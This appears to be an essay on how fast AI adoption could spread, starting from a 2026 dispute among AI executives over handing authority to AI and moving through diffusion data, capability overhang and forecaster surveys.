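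On November 25, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. The report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), relies on unnamed sources for this, so it is hard to tell how common the view is. It also cites public remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. That step would most weaken soldiers' ability to refuse orders. But Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide less well than AI.

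Mills contrasted these remarks with those of two rivals. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

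Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that gains in efficiency or security would never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems by itself, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its story.

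Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). The criticism seems fair, since all these companies sell systems that take over increasingly complex work, and Altman's stated position is close to Amodei's.

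The distinction between governing and completing a task is clear enough for a single car but less so for a whole country, because Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing control through thousands of separate decisions to automate a task, none of which hands over the government. A leader who sincerely opposes a handover could still approve every one of those decisions.

Governments have so far spoken in general terms. On November 30 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" under which people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check developers' work, and AI would serve the public good.

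Burnham was mainly worried about AI that builds its own successors. In a transcript included in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he reads to a parliamentary committee from a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute calls it "highly uncertain" how far this will go. The announcement doesn't mention which physical jobs people should keep or who could disconnect a data centre by hand, though stepping in when AI goes wrong could eventually depend on both.

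## How fast the gap could close

People will keep their power over AI, and slow organisations will keep delaying some of its harms, only until the deployment gap closes. For most earlier technologies, the gap between what they could do and how much people used them took decades to close.

### First use and heavy use

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, a country began to use a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay was shorter for newer technologies, averaging more than a century for steamships but less than ten years for the internet.

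Starting to use a technology is different from using it heavily. A country with a few hundred tractors has adopted the tractor, even if most of its farmers still plough with oxen. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) measures the two separately, using data from the last two centuries. It finds that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they start using new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them. In the paper's model, these two changes account for 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

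People have been exceptionally quick to try AI. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and had more than 800 million weekly users by January 2026. OpenAI has since reported that about one in six internet-connected people use it every week, as do more than 2 million businesses, twice as many as a year earlier. Heavy use is less common, even among paying customers. According to OpenAI, 19% of the people who used ChatGPT each month through their employer's paid plan had never tried its data analysis, and 14% had never used its reasoning.

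### The trend so far

Official surveys show steady growth in firms' use of AI. Eurostat found that 8% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share rose from 18% at the end of 2025 to 19.8% in early May 2026.

Technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On the simplest such curve, the odds of use (the number of users divided by the number of non-users) grow by the same percentage each year. The EU's odds rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, 80% of its enterprises would use AI by about 2031. At the American rate, reaching that level would take roughly nine years, but that rate is based on a change of less than two percentage points in a few months, which is a weak basis for any forecast. Both projections are for any use of AI, however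 slight.

Anthropic comes closer to measuring depth of use by tracking the share of jobs where people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. It reports that this share rose from 36% in data from January 2025 to 49% by November. The latest figure, from February 2026, is still about 49% (Anthropic (2026)).

The later figures pool all of Anthropic's samples to date, so a task counts if it has ever appeared often enough. The total can therefore rise simply because Anthropic has looked at more conversations, and it can't fall if people stop using Claude for a task. Like observed exposure, it also doesn't rise when more people hand over a task that already counts, so these figures don't show that fast growth was followed by a halt. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared before, which suggests that most of the growth is now in how much people use Claude for familiar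 tasks.

Estimates based on short periods can also change quickly. Anthropic (2026) compared how much each US state used Claude, relative to its working-age population, in August and November 2025. In its model, a state's distance from the average, measured in logarithms, shrinks by a constant factor β every three months, so the time it takes to halve is

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(β) quarters

Important 20th-century technologies took about half a century to spread across the country, which fits a β of 0.99 and means the gap takes about 17 years to halve. The two samples gave a β of about 0.77, which shortens that to roughly eight months, and Anthropic estimated that use could be equal across states in two to five years. After one more sample, it lengthened that estimate to five to nine years, PPC Land reports. The gap between countries widened slightly. Even if use became equal across states, it might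 still be very low in all of them.

The share of conversations on Claude's website that were automated has also changed direction, rising from 41% in January 2025 to about 49% in August, then falling to 45% in November. Anthropic thinks new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still sees an underlying trend towards automation.

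### What could be faster this time

AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's systems, whereas electric motors and telephone switches could not help prepare factories and exchanges for their installation. In the earlier invoice example, a connection that cost $30,000 a year was worthwhile only for a firm with more than about 266 invoices a month, even if the agent cost nothing to run. If AI cut the cost of the connection to $3,000 a year, the threshold would fall to about 27 invoices a month, making the connection worthwhile for many small firms.

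The people who know a process best may be able to build the connection themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks. The more they knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. An invoice clerk who knows which supplier bills freight separately may therefore get a more useful program than a programmer who doesn't. But someone still has to maintain the program, and the accountant's pension checker went unused partly because nobody had that job.

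Agents may also require less staff retraining than earlier machines did, since they take instructions in ordinary language and can use software designed for people. Changing the product can be enough to make people delegate more. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A difference remained when both groups used the same model, so Claude Code users' choice of stronger models doesn't fully explain it.

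Heavy use of AI can grow quickly when few obstacles remain. At Anthropic, for example, the ratio of agents' hours to employees' hours doubled roughly every two months between March and August 2026. Staff did have to learn how to supervise agents, and Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise.

Competition adds pressure to automate. If a firm earns a 5% profit on its sales and a rival uses AI to cut prices by 10%, the firm can't match those prices for long without cutting its own costs. It then has a reason to accept a reorganisation its managers had been avoiding. Courts and pension offices face little of this pressure.

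### What better models do not speed up

Some of the delay has little to do with how good the models are. Britain's Law Commission began reviewing the law on self-driving vehicles in 2018, Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, and the government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. Part of that time went on deciding who should be liable. Under the Act, a company is responsible for how the car drives itself, and the person in the driving seat is largely immune from prosecution for it. Better driving software would have strengthened the case for the law, but ministers would still have had to consult and Parliament would still have had to vote.

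Construction is slow for other reasons. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. AI could help engineers study these requests faster, but it can't do the physical construction. New data centres and automated factories may need power from such projects.

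Trust takes time partly for statistical reasons. Suppose a hospital won't stop checking an AI system until it is 95% confident that the system makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000. By a standard rule of thumb, it needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a serious mistake, which takes about four years at 20 cases a day. A better model is more likely to pass the test, but the test still takes just as long. If the supplier replaces the model every six months and the hospital starts counting again each time, the hospital will never finish the test. Twenty such hospitals could finish it in 75 days by pooling their results, so pooling results would save more time here than a better model.

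The speed-up formula also applies to adoption. If a firm takes ten years to automate a process and spends six of them waiting for laws, buildings and evidence, an AI that did everything else instantly would only cut the total to six years. The firm could do better by starting the other work while it waits, or by choosing processes where mistakes do little harm and no new law is needed, which is a good reason to expect accounts departments to change long before hospitals or courts.

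### Time to adapt, or a sudden release?

People disagree about whether a wide gap is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that slow diffusion gives institutions time to find faults and write rules. Others worry about a capability overhang, in which ability builds up unused until an obstacle falls and everyone puts it to work at once. They think holding back now makes the later change more abrupt. OpenAI's chief executive made a related argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), preferring a gradual transition to a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening.

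Whether firms adopt AI gradually or all at once matters more than how long they delay. Suppose AI can do 20% of the work in an industry today and 10 percentage points more each year, so it can do 80% in six years. If firms are always three years behind, at most 10 points of the work can shift to AI in any one year. If a rule instead keeps AI's share of the work at 5% until the sixth year, and firms then catch up within months, 75 points shift in a single year. The second case has more years of calm, but workers, customers and regulators learn little from them because they see so little automation.

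Video and telephone appointments in American medicine spread rapidly in early 2020. The technology was old, but its use had hardly grown for years, and Medicare paid for such visits only in limited circumstances, mostly in rural areas. In March the government lifted many of the restrictions because of the pandemic. The share of Medicare primary care visits that took place remotely rose from 0.1% in February to 43.5% in April, according to the Department of Health and Human Services. The pandemic also gave patients an urgent reason to stay at home, so the rule change doesn't explain the whole increase.

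That was possible because one rule and one habit had held back almost every doctor, and both gave way at the same time. Unclear liability for payments by AI agents could be a similar obstacle, since a single court ruling or law might free every bank at once. Missing records are different because each firm has to fix its own, at its own pace. A sudden jump in adoption is therefore plausible in an industry where everyone is waiting for the same change, but unlikely across the whole economy in one year.

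OpenAI's January 2026 report *Ending the Capability Overhang* is about a different danger, inequality. OpenAI uses "overhang" to mean the gap itself, and predicts that it "will not disappear on its own and may even widen". In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne warns that countries that lag behind may find it hard to catch up. He runs OpenAI for Countries, a programme that the report promotes to governments as a remedy. The prediction doesn't imply that unused ability will be released all at once.

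OpenAI earns money when people use its models more, so its evidence needs particular care. Its report measures depth of use by counting the tokens a model spends on reasoning, which reflects the model's effort rather than the user's gain. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises the report for equating the two, and for not mentioning that OpenAI would benefit most from greater use. The report also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose work suits AI better would both use those features and save time.

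The size of the gap also depends on which users OpenAI compares. Its heaviest subscribers use seven times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber, and its own employees use 15 times as much. Subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest average use, ahead of subscribers in many richer countries. OpenAI acknowledges that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it there are probably unusually keen.

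Better data could help decide between the two views of delay, because they imply different patterns:

| What to measure | Delay gives time to adapt | Delay stores up a sudden release |
|---|---|---|
| When firms in an industry stop checking each case | Spread over many years | Bunched within months |
| Time from first trial to unchecked use | Stays long as models improve | Gets much shorter |
| What firms do while they wait | Test systems, set limits, practise manual work | Very little |

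So far, surveys of firms fit gradual adoption, while the growth in agents' hours at Anthropic shows that a single organisation can change within months. Neither settles the dispute. A firm that already uses AI will answer yes to a survey asking whether it does, both before and after it hands its whole accounts department over to AI. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow the same firms month by month and record what share of their cases go through without a person, what had delayed automation, and whether the firms could still do the work by hand.

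The last row of the table may matter most, because delay helps only those who use the extra time, and the Office of Personnel Management did little with the decades it had.

### What forecasters were asked

Forecasts of automation can look contradictory because they answer different questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and told respondents to assume this would happen by the end of the century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events.

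Because the dates assume the milestone will be reached, they make an early arrival seem more likely than forecasters think it is. Someone who gives the milestone a 70% chance of happening this century, and an even chance of happening by 2050 if it does, thinks there is a 35% chance that it will happen by 2050. The word "every" also makes the dates later. If AI surpassed all accountants, lawyers and programmers but not the best psychotherapists, the milestone would not have been reached, even though most office work could already have changed.

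Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked about much nearer dates. They surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of Anthropic's staff in August:

| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of the respondent's current work | 5% of workers | Over half |
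| Average share of the respondent's working hours that AI could do | 28% of workers' hours | 75% |

The averages in the last row come from a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased models than the public does, but they have a financial interest in AI's success and work among enthusiasts. The two groups were also describing different jobs, so an engineer at Anthropic and a roofer could both be right about their own work.

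Part of the disagreement is about how much time AI already saves. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, the median projected US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double in less than four and a half years. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference between the two groups' projections, according to a summary of the study.

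All of the expectations in the table are about what AI will be able to do. How much people will use it is a separate question, and Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the economy in 2030, has users enter the two separately. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will be able to run an accounts department without supervision in 2028, and that 1% of departments will let it do so that year. They can still disagree about how fast the odds of use will grow after that:

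| Growth in the odds each year | Half of departments automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2053 | 2065 |
| 60%, as for any use of AI in the EU | 2038 | 2042 |
| 200% | 2032 | 2034 |

The first and last rows differ by 21 years for half of departments and by 31 years for 90%, even though they assume the same technology. If the middle row uses the right starting date, it is probably too fast, because firms find it much easier to start using AI than to stop checking its work. Cost adds another delay for physical work. Anthropic projects that robots could take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10% of tasks.

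Firms can also start using AI earlier than a forecast of its capability suggests. A firm can use AI for accounting before it beats nine out of ten accountants if a weaker system is good enough and far cheaper, and some managers will stop checking the system's work before they should. A forecaster could therefore expect the Institute's milestone in 2050 and, without contradiction, expect most invoices to be processed without a person by 2035.
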